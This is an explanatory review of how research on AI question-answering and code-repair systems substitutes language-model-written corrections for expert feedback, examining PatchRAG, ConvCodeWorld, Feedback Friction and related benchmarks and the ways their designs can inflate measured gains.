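# Using language-model question-answer pairs in place of expert corrections

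## Expert corrections and why studies simulate them

An expert correction is feedback in which a person with domain knowledge identifies an AI system's error, gives the right answer, or does both. People often correct deployed question-answering systems, and some evaluations now measure whether a system answers better after being corrected. In several of these evaluations, a language model, the *feedback model*, writes the corrections instead of an expert, often as question-answer pairs. The researchers treat these *synthetic corrections* as though a specialist had supplied them. The *system under test* is the AI system that receives the corrections and whose later answers are scored.

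Suppose a maintenance firm has an assistant that searches its manuals. A technician asks it, "How often do we test the relief valve on a type B boiler?" The assistant finds the 2019 manual and answers, "twelve months". A safety engineer corrects it, "No, six months since the 2024 bulletin. The manual is out of date." A week later a colleague asks, "What's the inspection interval for safety valves on type B units?" If the assistant uses the correction, it answers, "six months". But the two questions share few words, so a system that looked up old questions by their wording alone could easily fail to match them.

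The assistant in this case uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds documents and a language model reads them before it answers. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard way to give models information that was absent from their training. The engineer's correction also has to be kept somewhere. One option is to retrain the model on it, and another is to save it in a *feedback memory*, a store of past corrections that the system searches alongside its documents.

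Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback*, built such a memory at Intel. A user types a comment in free text, and a language model uses the conversation to rewrite it as a cleaned-up question and a statement that makes sense on its own. For example, "Wrong, it is Donald Trump" becomes a sentence that says who the US president is and includes a date. When a later question is close enough in meaning to a stored one, the system adds the stored fact to the answering model's input. Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, store a similar record containing the question, the corrected answer and an *evidence passage*, the document text that supports the answer.

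A benchmark stores an answer to each question, called the *ground-truth label*, and a program scores the system's answer by comparing it with this label. *Exact match* is 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. If the label is "six months", the answer "six months" scores 1 and "every six months" scores 0. *F1* gives credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the label) and recall (the share of the label's words that occur in the answer). For "every six months", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. Both metrics compare only strings, so the wrong answer "twelve months" and the correct answer "6 months" both get an F1 of 0.5.

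### Four properties of a real correction

A simulation can copy some features of the engineer's message and omit others. The four most important features are what triggers the correction, what knowledge it contains, what form it takes, and which future cases it applies to.

People usually correct a system because they have noticed an error. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, describe feedback as information that comes after the system has acted. Real corrections are therefore a selected sample of a system's errors, because readers don't complain about mistakes that look right to them. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users of chat assistants and identified verifiability as one of four barriers to good feedback. They also cite a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 3.89% contain any feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User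 Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the opening request in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of the messages at later turns. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers conversations of every length and the second covers late turns of long conversations.

The engineer knew that the bulletin gives six months and that it overrides the manual. The first fact is in the bulletin, but the second may not be written down anywhere. How much knowledge a correction conveys also depends on who gives it. For that reason, *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which models repair their own code over several turns, simulates both a novice and an expert helper. The novice mostly restates the error messages and may offer wrong advice or none, while the expert locates the fault and explains how to fix it.

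Corrections also come in different forms. Liu and colleagues sort negative feedback into four types, taken from earlier work: the user rephrases the request, points out an error without correcting it, points out an error and says how to correct it, or asks for missing information. Only the third type converts readily into a question-answer pair. Many real comments contain much less information, and Sharma and colleagues quote "The flow is not natural" and "wrong" as typical. Testing a system only on complete pairs leaves out the work of interpreting such comments.

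The last property is scope. The engineer's correction should apply to every question about type B relief valves and none about type A, though she didn't state that limit. Designers of memory systems have begun to record such limits. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), a memory for language agents, stores each correction with the conditions under which it applies. For example, it retrieves a fix for a database query that left out a boundary value only if the new request is inclusive ("at least") and the column types are compatible. *MindMemOS* (2026) does not save corrections to its long-term memory if they matter only for the current task.

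Applying a correction outside its scope can make a system less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns corrections into reusable rules. Before feedback, its F1, which here compares values in a table of trials, was 100% on 17 questions about one class of cancer drug. After feedback, the system reused a rule learned for a neighbouring class of question, and its F1 fell to 5.9%.

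### Why a model takes the expert's place

The most obvious reason to simulate expert corrections is cost. In the most expensive run of Han and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o wrote 15,905 turns of feedback for $215. They estimated that people would have cost about $14,800, assuming 96 seconds a turn and the average US private-sector wage of $35.04 an hour. Experts would probably cost more, since they tend to earn more than the average worker. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) predicts that expert supervision will get more expensive as model outputs grow more complex. Its own experiments use a language model as the "expert", which it lists as a simplification.

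Secrecy is another reason to simulate expert corrections. Experts correct AI systems mostly in firms, hospitals and AI laboratories, which have reasons to keep the records private. Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2025), in *The future of open human feedback*, observe that frontier laboratories collect most human feedback on language models and do not share it. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) drew on the operational logs of Chinese enterprises, but the raw data could not be published for privacy and compliance reasons. The published version has the sensitive content removed and comes with a pipeline for generating synthetic data. Sun and colleagues went further and generated an entire imaginary company, with about 500,000 documents from chat, email, issue trackers and similar sources.

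The scientific reason for simulating expert corrections is comparability, which is the hardest problem to solve with a bigger budget. If two assistants make different mistakes, an expert will correct different things in each, and a later gap in their scores will reflect both the quality of the systems and the luck of which corrections each received. A feedback model can give both the same text, or at least apply one consistent standard to both. Han and colleagues also offer a frozen version of their benchmark, in which every model works from the recorded code of one weak model and the feedback on it. Rankings on the frozen version correlated with those on the live version at 0.82 to 0.99.

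Instead of using a feedback model, Roy Choudhury and colleagues passed the benchmark's reference answers for 299 questions directly into the system's learning mechanism, because this "gave a consistent signal". F1 on 1,201 other questions rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. No clinician used the system, and they conclude only that corrections can be retained and transferred, without estimating the expert effort involved. The 299 questions were also drawn at random, so the experiment gained full control over the corrections by removing their usual trigger, which is someone noticing an error.

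Studies in this literature use language models both to write corrections and to grade answers, and the two roles are easy to confuse. In Pelc and colleagues' test on current events, people wrote the feedback and a language model graded the answers, whose average score rose from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5. Bang and colleagues instead had GPT-4 write the corrections and scored the answers with exact match and F1. Poor grading gives a wrong measure of what the system has learned. Simulating experts raises a different problem, because poor feedback changes what there is to learn. Better grading would measure the result more accurately but would not fix the feedback.

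### From human feedback to a learned simulator

The practice has a clear precedent in research on database queries. A text-to-SQL parser translates a question in ordinary English into SQL, a language for querying databases. *Speak to your Parser* (Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah, 2020) introduced SPLASH, a dataset for testing whether a parser could correct a wrong query after a user explained the problem.

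To collect real errors, the researchers trained an existing parser on most of a public question set, ran it on the rest, and kept the queries that differed from the stored correct ones, along with some near misses. Ten crowd workers who knew no SQL then saw each question, an overview of the database and a plain-English explanation of the query. They judged whether the query answered the question and, if it did not, wrote a correction of at most 15 tokens (roughly, words). For example, when asked for all locations whose names contain "film", the parser fetched addresses, and the worker wrote, "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations".

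Each annotation took six minutes on average, nearly four times as long as Han and colleagues later assumed for a turn of coding feedback. After other workers had paraphrased the comments, the dataset held 9,314 pairs of question and feedback. In a sample of 200, 81.5% of the comments fully described the repair, 13.5% described part of it, and 5% only restated the question. The incomplete comments tended to occur where the parser had made serious errors.

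The judging step also mattered. The workers accepted 279 queries that did not match the stored answer, and a manual check found that 95.5% of these were equivalent to it. A simulator that treats every mismatch as an error would have issued corrections for those equivalent queries too.

The best model in the study repaired about 25% of the wrong queries. When the researchers shuffled the comments so that each query got one written for a different query, the figure dropped to 5.6%, so the model was using the comments' content. Elgohary and other colleagues followed with *NL-EDIT* (2021), which predicts edits to a query instead of rewriting it and reached 41%.

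Human comments remained the bottleneck, and they covered only one parser's mistakes. In *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing*, Yan, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) therefore fine-tuned T5, a general-purpose language model, on the human feedback in SPLASH so that it could write the comments instead. The simulator has access to both the wrong query and the correct one, so it only has to describe the correction, not work it out. In the version that worked best, a program first writes out the difference between the queries in stock phrases ("find X in place of Y"), and T5 rewrites these to be more like what a user would type.

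Yan and colleagues built an automatic score for whether a comment describes the right repair. To check it against human judgment, they asked computer science graduate students to rate simulated comments for 50 examples. The score's rank correlation with the students' ratings was 0.19, which is weak agreement, though higher than the 0.03 and 0.08 for two standard text-similarity measures.

In the more convincing check, Yan and colleagues tested a repair model only on comments written by people. They had trained it on the SPLASH training data plus about 2,400 simulated comments on the errors of a second parser, EditSQL. Adding the simulated comments raised the model's accuracy from 25.70% to 29.22% on EditSQL's errors and from 31.15% to 33.10% on the SPLASH test set. Adding the stock phrases without T5's rewording changed neither figure, which suggests that human-like wording accounted for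 some of the gain. When they kept only 5%, 10% or 20% of the human training comments and simulated the rest, the repair model performed nearly as well as one trained on the full human set.

These gains are modest and rest on a single random seed. The EditSQL test comes from just 179 errors that Elgohary and colleagues had annotated, so 3.5 points is about six questions at most. Yan and colleagues had also removed errors that call for adding or deleting a whole subquery, because they considered human feedback on them too noisy. But the test design was sound, because the model was trained with simulated comments and tested on comments from people, so misleading simulated comments would have lowered the score.

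Later in 2023, *MINT* (2023) made simulated feedback part of the test itself. In this benchmark of problem solving over several turns, GPT-4 plays the user who comments on each attempt. *MINT* reports a human experiment in which GPT-4's comments resembled human-written ones, but warns that they may not cover everything real users would say. Han and colleagues also put simulated feedback in the test, as do Bang and colleagues, who use GPT-4 as the expert. An unrealistically helpful simulator raises the score in such tests, and readers cannot detect this from the score alone.

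## A study that used model-written question-answer pairs as expert corrections

RAG benchmarks normally test a system that doesn't change between questions. Bang and colleagues, whose study appeared in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, wanted to measure what happens when someone corrects the system along the way, a problem they call *feedback adaptation*. The system receives questions one after another, and when an answer is wrong or unsatisfactory, someone supplies feedback, such as the right answer. The system has adapted if its later answers to questions with the same meaning reflect that feedback, even when the wording is different.

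The study measures adaptation in two ways. *Post-feedback performance* is the system's score on questions to which corrections apply, after it has received those corrections. *Correction lag* is how long the system takes to act on a correction. Two assistants with equal accuracy can differ greatly in lag. One may stop answering "twelve months" within seconds of the engineer's message, while the other repeats it until it is next retrained.

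The test questions come from three public benchmarks. Natural Questions pairs Google searches with Wikipedia articles, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles. Bang and colleagues score the first two with exact match and HotpotQA with F1. Language models wrote all the feedback. The researchers' system, PatchRAG, keeps corrections in a feedback memory and never retrains. They present it as a minimal example, not a finished product, and compare it with two methods that do retrain.

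### Two recipes for the pairs

The memory holds question-answer pairs from two sources, which are best kept apart as background pairs and expert pairs.

The background pairs stand in for the feedback that a deployed system would already have collected. The researchers split the document collection into chunks, gave each chunk to Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and told it to write question-answer pairs that check understanding of the text. The memory stores each pair with its chunk and holds about 150,000 items for TriviaQA.

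No user asked these questions, and no system had answered them wrongly. Hardly anyone would ask some of them. For example, one pair written from a passage about karate asks "What do organizations hold?" and answers that they hold competitions from local to international level. Background pairs work more like an automatically generated FAQ, an older technique that makes documents easier to find by attaching likely questions to them. Bang and colleagues discuss this technique as related work.

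The expert pairs are the synthetic corrections proper, though no expert took part. GPT-4 wrote them as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives an evaluation question and paraphrases it.
2. GPT-4 receives the paraphrase and the evidence passage for the original question, and writes an answer.
3. The memory stores the paraphrase, GPT-4's answer and the passage as one item.

Suppose a benchmark built from the maintenance firm's documents includes the question "How often do we test the relief valve on a type B boiler?" The ground-truth label is "six months", and the gold evidence is the 2024 bulletin. GPT-4 might paraphrase the question as "What's the inspection interval for safety valves on type B units?" Given this paraphrase and the bulletin, it then answers "six months". The paraphrase, the answer and the bulletin go into the memory. At test time the system gets the original question, which the memory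 doesn't contain, and a program compares its answer with the label.

GPT-4 never receives the label, and Bang and colleagues describe its answers as independent of the ground-truth labels. It also doesn't receive the assistant's wrong answer, so the method would give the same pair whether the assistant had answered "twelve months", "six months" or nothing. The paper prints the prompt for Llama but not the prompts for GPT-4, so anyone repeating the study would have to guess how strongly to tell GPT-4 to change the original wording.

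### How a stored pair reaches the answering model

When a new question arrives, PatchRAG has to find the relevant items among all those in memory. An embedding model called bge-m3 turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity, written sim, measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 when they are the same and near 0 when they are unrelated. PatchRAG gives each stored item *i* the score

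S = λ · sim(q, q_i) + (1 − λ) · sim(q, c_i)

where q is the new question, q_i is the stored question and c_i is the stored passage. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and Bang and colleagues set it to 0.5 throughout their main experiments. The stored answer plays no part in the search.

The following table applies the formula to the boiler question, using invented similarities. The first row is the expert pair from above, and the second is a background pair that Llama might have written from the 2019 manual's page on relief valves.

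| Stored question | Stored passage | sim(q, q_i) | sim(q, c_i) | S at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What's the inspection interval for safety valves on type B units?" | 2024 bulletin | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.69 |
| "When did the firm issue this manual?" | 2019 manual, relief valves | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.515 |

A search that compared the question only with passages (λ = 0) would rank the outdated manual above the bulletin, by 0.68 to 0.56. Adding the similarity between the two questions reverses that order. With these numbers, the expert pair comes first whenever λ is above about 0.2.

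PatchRAG then builds a prompt from the best matches. The prompt lists five questions with their answers, then the retrieved passages, then an instruction to answer the new question in a few words using these pairs and passages. The model's weights do not change. The ordinary RAG system uses the same prompt without the pairs.

The template doesn't mark pairs as coming from an expert or give their dates. If Llama had written a pair from the 2019 manual with the answer "twelve months", it could appear in the prompt next to GPT-4's "six months", and the answering model would have no indication of which to trust.

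### Scores before and after the corrections

Although the definition describes a stream of questions, Bang and colleagues score each method only twice, first with just the background pairs and then with the expert pairs added. The evaluation questions stay the same, so a change in the score reflects the new pairs and not a change in what users ask. With only two measurements, the experiment can't show what happens as corrections accumulate over months and begin to contradict one another, a problem the paper leaves open.

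The main comparison method in the PatchRAG study is retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, from *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024). Each training example consists of a question, some documents and a worked answer. In some examples, the documents include a "golden" one that supports the answer, along with *distractors*, which don't help. The other examples contain only distractors. The aim is to teach the model to pick out useful text and ignore the rest. The study's other comparison method is training with golden documents alone. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way often did worse than models that had seen distractors.

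All three methods use Llama-3 8B to write answers. The table gives each score before and after the expert pairs.

| Method | Natural Questions (exact match) | TriviaQA (exact match) | HotpotQA (F1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden-only training | 35.3 → 40.2 | 75.5 → 80.0 | 43.7 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 56.1 |
| RAFT | 36.4 → 41.9 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 44.6 → 49.4 | 52.5 → 57.3 |
| PatchRAG | 36.2 → 49.8 | 76.8 → 83.9 | 44.8 → 53.2 | 52.6 → 62.3 |

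PatchRAG and RAFT start with nearly the same average score, but PatchRAG gains 9.7 points and RAFT gains 4.8. The averages mix exact match with F1, so they are useful for ranking the methods but aren't percentages of correct answers. PatchRAG's lead is widest on Natural Questions, at 7.9 points, and less than half that on the other two benchmarks. The paper reports single scores without error bars.

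The "before" scores already include a large gain from the background pairs. Ordinary RAG, which uses no pairs, scored 28.7, 67.1 and 28.5 on the three benchmarks, an average of 41.4 (the paper prints 42.1). PatchRAG with only Llama's background pairs averaged 52.6, about 11 points higher, although those pairs corrected nothing. Adding the expert pairs raised the average to 62.3, a smaller gain of about 10 points. Comparing that final score with ordinary RAG would therefore make the effect of the corrections look more than twice as large as it was.

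Another experiment separated how much the expert pairs help by leading the search to the right passage from how much they help by giving the model an answer. When Bang and colleagues used the pairs only for the search and left their text out of the prompt, PatchRAG scored 45.6, 77.8 and 47.6, an average of 57.0, which is about the same as RAFT's 57.3. Putting the pairs in the prompt added 4.2, 6.1 and 5.6 points. PatchRAG's overall lead over RAFT therefore depends on the answering model having the pairs in its prompt, including the answers that GPT-4 wrote.

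The search's success also depends heavily on how GPT-4 made the pairs. On HotpotQA, the expert pairs hardly improved a version that compares the new question only with passages, as ordinary RAG does, while a version that compares it only with stored questions gained 21.0 points. Bang and colleagues conclude that for corrections to carry over, a system needs to match what users are asking as well as the content of documents. That is plausible, as the boiler example shows, but their memory contains a paraphrase of every test question, which is the best possible case for matching questions with questions. In a real deployment, many new questions would have no paraphrase in memory.

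### The measurement of correction lag

Bang and colleagues define correction lag as the time until the system "consistently produces corrected outputs" on questions with the same meaning, but they measure the time from receiving the feedback until the updated system is ready for new questions. For PatchRAG, this is the time it takes to add items to a database. The trained methods have to finish a training run, even with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces compute by training only a small set of added weights.

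To test whether faster training could match PatchRAG's update speed, the researchers cut the number of training steps, down to about 5% of the full run, and measured the results on TriviaQA. The lag shrank, but the score fell sharply, and even the shortest run was slower than PatchRAG's update. They plot the lags but don't list the times. They do report how long each method took to answer a question afterwards, and the times were nearly the same, at 475 milliseconds for PatchRAG and 483 for RAFT, so the five extra pairs in the prompt add little time.

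The ordering is surely right, since writing to a database is faster than training a model. But a system can be ready without its answers having been corrected. After the update, PatchRAG still failed exact match on 50.2% of Natural Questions, though its memory held a correction for each one. Some of those answers may have been correct but worded differently from the label. Where the answer was really wrong, the correction never took effect, so the lag, as the study defines it, never ends. The measurement still counts those questions as updated almost at once. A measure closer to the definition would require asking the system each question repeatedly after the correction, recording when the answer becomes right and stays right, and separately reporting the questions for which that never happens.

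Deployed memories also have delays that the experiment omits, though these are not flaws in PatchRAG. Pelc and colleagues process user comments in periodic batches, so a comment has no effect until the next batch runs. *Iterate Until Retrieved* (Hazoom, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that answer support questions for business customers. By default, a new correction waits until an administrator or knowledge owner at the customer approves it. At such a company, the engineer's message might wait longer for approval than a small training run would take.

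### How the pairs compare with real corrections

The engineer corrected the assistant because she noticed an error. In the PatchRAG experiment, every evaluation question gets a correction, even if the system had answered it correctly. This departs from the study's definition of feedback, which follows a wrong or unsatisfactory answer. PatchRAG scored 76.8 on TriviaQA before it received the expert pairs, so about three quarters of the "corrections" went to questions it already answered correctly.

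Giving every test question a correction affects the result in both directions. A question that the system already gets right can't contribute to the gain, and its answer may even become wrong. PatchRAG's net gain of 7.1 points on TriviaQA equals about 31% of the questions it had been missing, while its larger gain of 13.6 points on Natural Questions equals only about 21%. A study that corrected only errors could report these rates directly and separately count the good answers that a correction spoiled. But full coverage also makes the system look better than it would in practice, because real users leave most errors uncorrected.

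The content of a pair doesn't depend on the system's answer. Suppose one assistant answers "twelve months" because it found the old manual, and another answers "six months" but attributes it to the wrong valve. An engineer would correct them differently, but GPT-4 would write the same pair for both. This keeps the comparison fair, but it means no correction identifies a particular misunderstanding, such as trust in an outdated document. The knowledge in the pairs comes from an evidence passage that a benchmark had already attached to the question, and from whatever GPT-4 adds when interpreting it.

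The pairs are in almost the easiest format for PatchRAG to use. Each has a complete question, an explicit answer and a supporting passage, so the system doesn't have to interpret vague comments.

The experiment tests whether each correction carries over from the paraphrase to the original question, by scoring how often the system then answers correctly. It includes no matched questions that a correction should leave unaffected, such as a question about type A boilers when the correction is for type B. An irrelevant pair could still take one of the five places in the prompt and mislead the model. Any resulting errors would lower the overall score, but their cause could not be identified from it. Hazoom and colleagues checked separately for irrelevant corrections. They added real corrections to their customers' document collections, then asked 1,400 randomly chosen customer questions. The search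 returned a new correction for 20 of them, and a manual inspection found it relevant every time. This is reassuring about ordinary questions, but a random question will seldom fall just outside a correction's limits, where mistakes are most likely.

### Does messy feedback matter only at the point of collection?

Bang and colleagues accept that real feedback can be more varied, noisy and interactive than theirs, but reply that these complexities "primarily affect feedback acquisition rather than the propagation mechanisms" they study. Acquisition means getting a usable correction out of what people say, and propagation means carrying that correction through search and into the answers to later questions. If the two stages are separate, a study can start from clean question-answer pairs and still measure how well corrections propagate.

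Much of the mess in real feedback is indeed a problem of acquisition. Hazoom and colleagues used a classifier to find which of 5,000 pieces of feedback from their assistants contained enough information for a reusable factual statement. Only 42.3% of the feedback on the chat assistant passed, and 21.5% of the feedback on an assistant that reads support tickets. Most of the rest would never reach a memory like PatchRAG's, so leaving it out doesn't weaken a study of propagation.

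But real corrections also cause problems after this stage. Pelc and colleagues filled their memory with 210 comments that Intel users had written after marking an answer with a "dislike". They then asked reworded versions of 80 of the users' original questions. The search found relevant feedback for 95% of the questions, but a language-model judge found that the system used it in only 61% of its answers. In one case, a user had commented that a manufacturer used models a and b, and that model c belonged to a different manufacturer. The system had stored and retrieved this correction, but its new answer still listed all three models. Pelc and colleagues attribute the problem partly to how they inserted feedback into the prompt, so a better method might reduce it.

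The wording of a correction also affects whether a model acts on it. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a text containing one outdated fact, together with a single sentence correcting it. The questions required the model to combine two facts. Shepard kept only cases in which the model succeeded with a corrected text and failed with the outdated one, then expressed the same correction in several forms:

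| Form of the correction | Share of questions on which the model used it |
|---|---|
| Prose that names the question it answers | 92.9% |
| The revised fact alone | 44.4% |
| A labelled value that names no question | 10.6% |

PatchRAG's pairs always name a question. Shepard's setting is harder because the outdated text is in view, but easier because the correction repeats the test question, where PatchRAG has a paraphrase, so the percentages don't transfer. But every row in Shepard gave the same information in a different form, so form matters for more than acquisition. When a correction named the question but gave a wrong answer, the model adopted that answer 87.7% of the time, which suggests that naming the question makes a model comply rather than helping it judge relevance. A study whose corrections all name the question will tend to find that models follow them readily.

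The experiment also simulates later questions, another part of propagation. Hazoom and colleagues offer the most direct check on this part. They took 100 real corrections from seven business customers and tested whether the assistant could find them again, using 110 real questions from the customers' records and 300 paraphrases written by a language model. When they stored each correction as a plain factual note, the search found it for 52.3% of the real questions and 64.1% of the paraphrases. Adding a paraphrase of the user's original question to the note, which brings it closer to PatchRAG's format, raised these figures to 67.0% and 76.1%. They then had a model test each note against likely questions and rewrite it until the assistant could find it, which gave 77.3% and 93.7%.

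With every method the researchers tried, the search scored 9 to 19 points lower on real questions than on paraphrases. The true gap may be wider, because they selected real questions by their similarity to the one that had prompted the correction, which would exclude the most unusual phrasings. For example, one correction stated that only a workspace owner can reset another user's password. The search missed it for the query "user reset isn't working for my team lead", because a general article on resetting your own password matched the words better. PatchRAG's test stores a model-written paraphrase of the benchmark question and uses the question itself as the new query. The results on the 110 real questions suggest that this makes a stored correction easier to find than it would be in use.

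The defence best supports the narrow finding that PatchRAG uses clean, complete pairs better than the two trained methods do. It gives less support to the size of the gain, which depends on the form of the corrections and the wording of later questions. Even the ranking could change with poorer feedback. Bang and colleagues found that wrong, vague and missing answers all lowered PatchRAG's scores, but they did not test RAFT or golden-only training under the same conditions.

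## What the model writing the corrections is shown, and how much its feedback adds

In the PatchRAG experiment, GPT-4 saw a question and an evidence passage, but not the label or the assistant's answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave the feedback model the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) withheld the answer in its main runs and supplied it in separate runs. Han and colleagues gave GPT-4o a reference program when it played an expert.

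What the model is shown determines what kind of expert the synthetic corrections could represent. In the table, execution results are the output from compiling a program or running tests on it. In programming tasks, the reference program is both the final answer and the full solution.

| Study and condition | Question | Evidence passage | Wrong answer | Execution results | Final answer | Full solution | Expert it could represent |
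|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bang and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | A specialist who answers from a document without seeing the assistant's reply |
| Cupiał and colleagues, mathematics and language puzzles | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | A reviewer who has to work the problem out |
| Cupiał and colleagues, programming | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | A programmer who runs the code before commenting |
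| Han and colleagues, novice with test results | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | A user who can read an error message but not repair the code |
| Cupiał and colleagues, runs with the answer; Jiang and colleagues, tasks without solutions | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | A marker with an answer key |
| Jiang and colleagues, tasks with solutions | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | A tutor with the worked solution |
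| Han and colleagues, expert | yes | no | yes | in some runs | yes | yes | A programmer who has already solved the task |

The safety engineer in the boiler example fits none of these rows, because she had read the assistant's wrong answer and knew the bulletin, and no condition in the table supplies both a wrong answer and an evidence passage. Unlike her, the feedback models of Jiang and Cupiał write only after a program has found the answer wrong, so they don't have to work out whether there is an error.

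### Feedback from a model that has the answer

Jiang and colleagues asked how much a system can improve when it gets close to ideal feedback. The system answers a question, and if the answer doesn't match the label, GPT-4.1 mini reads the question, all the attempts so far and the correct answer, then explains what went wrong. The system tries again, for up to ten rounds. The study covered five models and nine tasks, including competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and trivia. For the mathematics, science and multiplication tasks, GPT-4.1 mini also had a full solution.

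The systems improved quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below their *target accuracy*, the score that an ideal model would reach by using all the feedback. Even the best systems fell 15% to 25% short of it on AIME and 3% to 8% short on GPQA. Another model, o4-mini, judged why two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved some of the problems. On the four tasks with published figures, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to the models not acting on clear, accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its judgments in a sample.

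Poor feedback explained many of the other failures, even though the feedback model, GPT-4.1 mini, was given the correct answer. It accounted for 25% to 31% of the unsolved cases on TriviaQA and on MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, where the model was given only the final answer. On AIME and GPQA, where it was also given the solution, the share was 0% to 14%. The missing solutions may explain this gap, since a model given only the answer has to work out the reasoning itself, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

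In one example, a homeowner missed two insurance payments before her house burned down. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct option in its prompt, yet it wrote that the insurer's duty to pay depended on the payments. o4-mini judged that this led the system away from the correct legal theory. A model given the correct answer can therefore still explain it wrongly, which makes its correction a poor substitute for an expert's.

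Another example raises doubts about the label. The question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also called the Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and cited Norman Borlaug, whose work on wheat in Mexico is where histories of the subject often start. The label was a different crop, so GPT-4.1 mini's feedback pointed away from wheat. Llama 4 Scout kept its answer, and Jiang and colleagues present the exchange as an example of resistance to feedback, though an agronomist might have agreed with Llama 4 Scout. A model that is shown the label will tend to give feedback that supports it, even when the label is wrong.

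To keep the feedback from revealing the answer, Jiang and colleagues prohibited this in the prompt and used a filter that replaced the answer with "[masked]" wherever a text pattern matched it. The filter masked every accepted form of the answer for TriviaQA, the letter of the correct option for multiple-choice tasks, and the partial products as well as the final answer for multiplication. They left other intermediate steps in to keep the feedback informative. Such a filter can't catch a comment that reveals the correct option by ruling out all the others.

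The study also tested the least informative feedback possible, a bare statement that the answer was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5% on GPQA with full feedback and still reached 85.9% with the bare statement. GPQA questions have four options, so a system that never repeated an answer would need at most four attempts. The systems often repeated answers, but much of that high score clearly came from having more tries. The explanations mattered more on AIME, where they raised Maverick's score from 46.6% to 73.3%, a gain of eight problems out of 30.

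### Simulated novices and experts

In Han and colleagues' benchmark, ConvCodeWorld, a model writes a Python program for each of 1,140 tasks and has up to ten turns to repair it. Each turn can include compiler messages, test results, and a comment that GPT-4o writes as a novice or an expert. When writing as an expert, GPT-4o compares the program with a correct reference program.

The following table gives the percentage of tasks that three models solved within ten turns. Every row except the first also includes compiler messages.

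| Feedback | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 46.0 | 31.4 | 21.8 |
| All test results | 70.5 | 40.0 | 23.0 |
| All test results and novice comments | 72.5 | 51.8 | 30.5 |
| Expert comments, no test results | 89.7 | 80.9 | 61.7 |
| Expert comments and all test results | 92.5 | 83.7 | 55.2 |

Novice comments raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12 points but added little for GPT-4, which could already use raw test results. Without test results, the novice had almost nothing to report because the programs nearly always compiled, and GPT-4's score stayed at 46.0. CodeLlama did worse when it received test results along with the expert's comments, perhaps because a small model struggles with several kinds of feedback at once.

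Replacing the novice with the expert raised scores by 20 to 32 points when all test results were available. The expert is given a different role from the novice and also has the reference program, which an experienced programmer reviewing a colleague's code usually lacks. The benchmark includes no expert without the reference program, so its results can't separate the effect of skill at diagnosing code from the effect of having the answer.

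The choice of simulated feedback provider also changes which model looks best. Without feedback, GPT-4o scored highest of the three OpenAI models, at 50.8%. With expert comments and no test results, it came last of the three, at 82.3%, slightly behind DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a much smaller open-weight model.

The expert prompt tells the feedback model not to leak the reference program, write updated code or reveal that it can see the reference. Han and colleagues checked compliance by searching the comments for "ground truth code". This phrase appears in the prompt, and a real programmer would have no reason to use it. GPT-4 used it in 51.1% of its comments, GPT-4 Turbo in 31.4% and GPT-4o in 2.5%, which is partly why they chose GPT-4o. Almost none of the comments included a rewritten program.

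They also compared the expert comments with the reference program itself. After one round, GPT-4 solved 70.0% of the tasks with the comments and 97.9% when given the program, so the comments were not copies of it. But some comments could still have revealed the program's one decisive line.

Some of the printed examples come close to that. In the worked example that the prompt gives GPT-4o to imitate, the reference program sorts a list with Python's built-in `sorted()`, and the comment recommends `sorted()`. In another comment, which Han and colleagues present as acceptable, GPT-4o writes out the exact corrected command for creating a ZIP file. Neither comment uses the forbidden phrase. How often the phrase appears also doesn't show how much the comments help. GPT-4 used it about twenty times as often as GPT-4o, yet its comments raised scores slightly less.

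Revealing a decisive line can be realistic, since a helpful colleague might well recommend `sorted()`. A comment that the researchers do count as a leak is harder to defend. It tells the system to rename a class `EmailRequestHandler` to match the reference, and to delete an error handler because the reference has none. An expert judging the program on its merits would have no reason to suggest either change.

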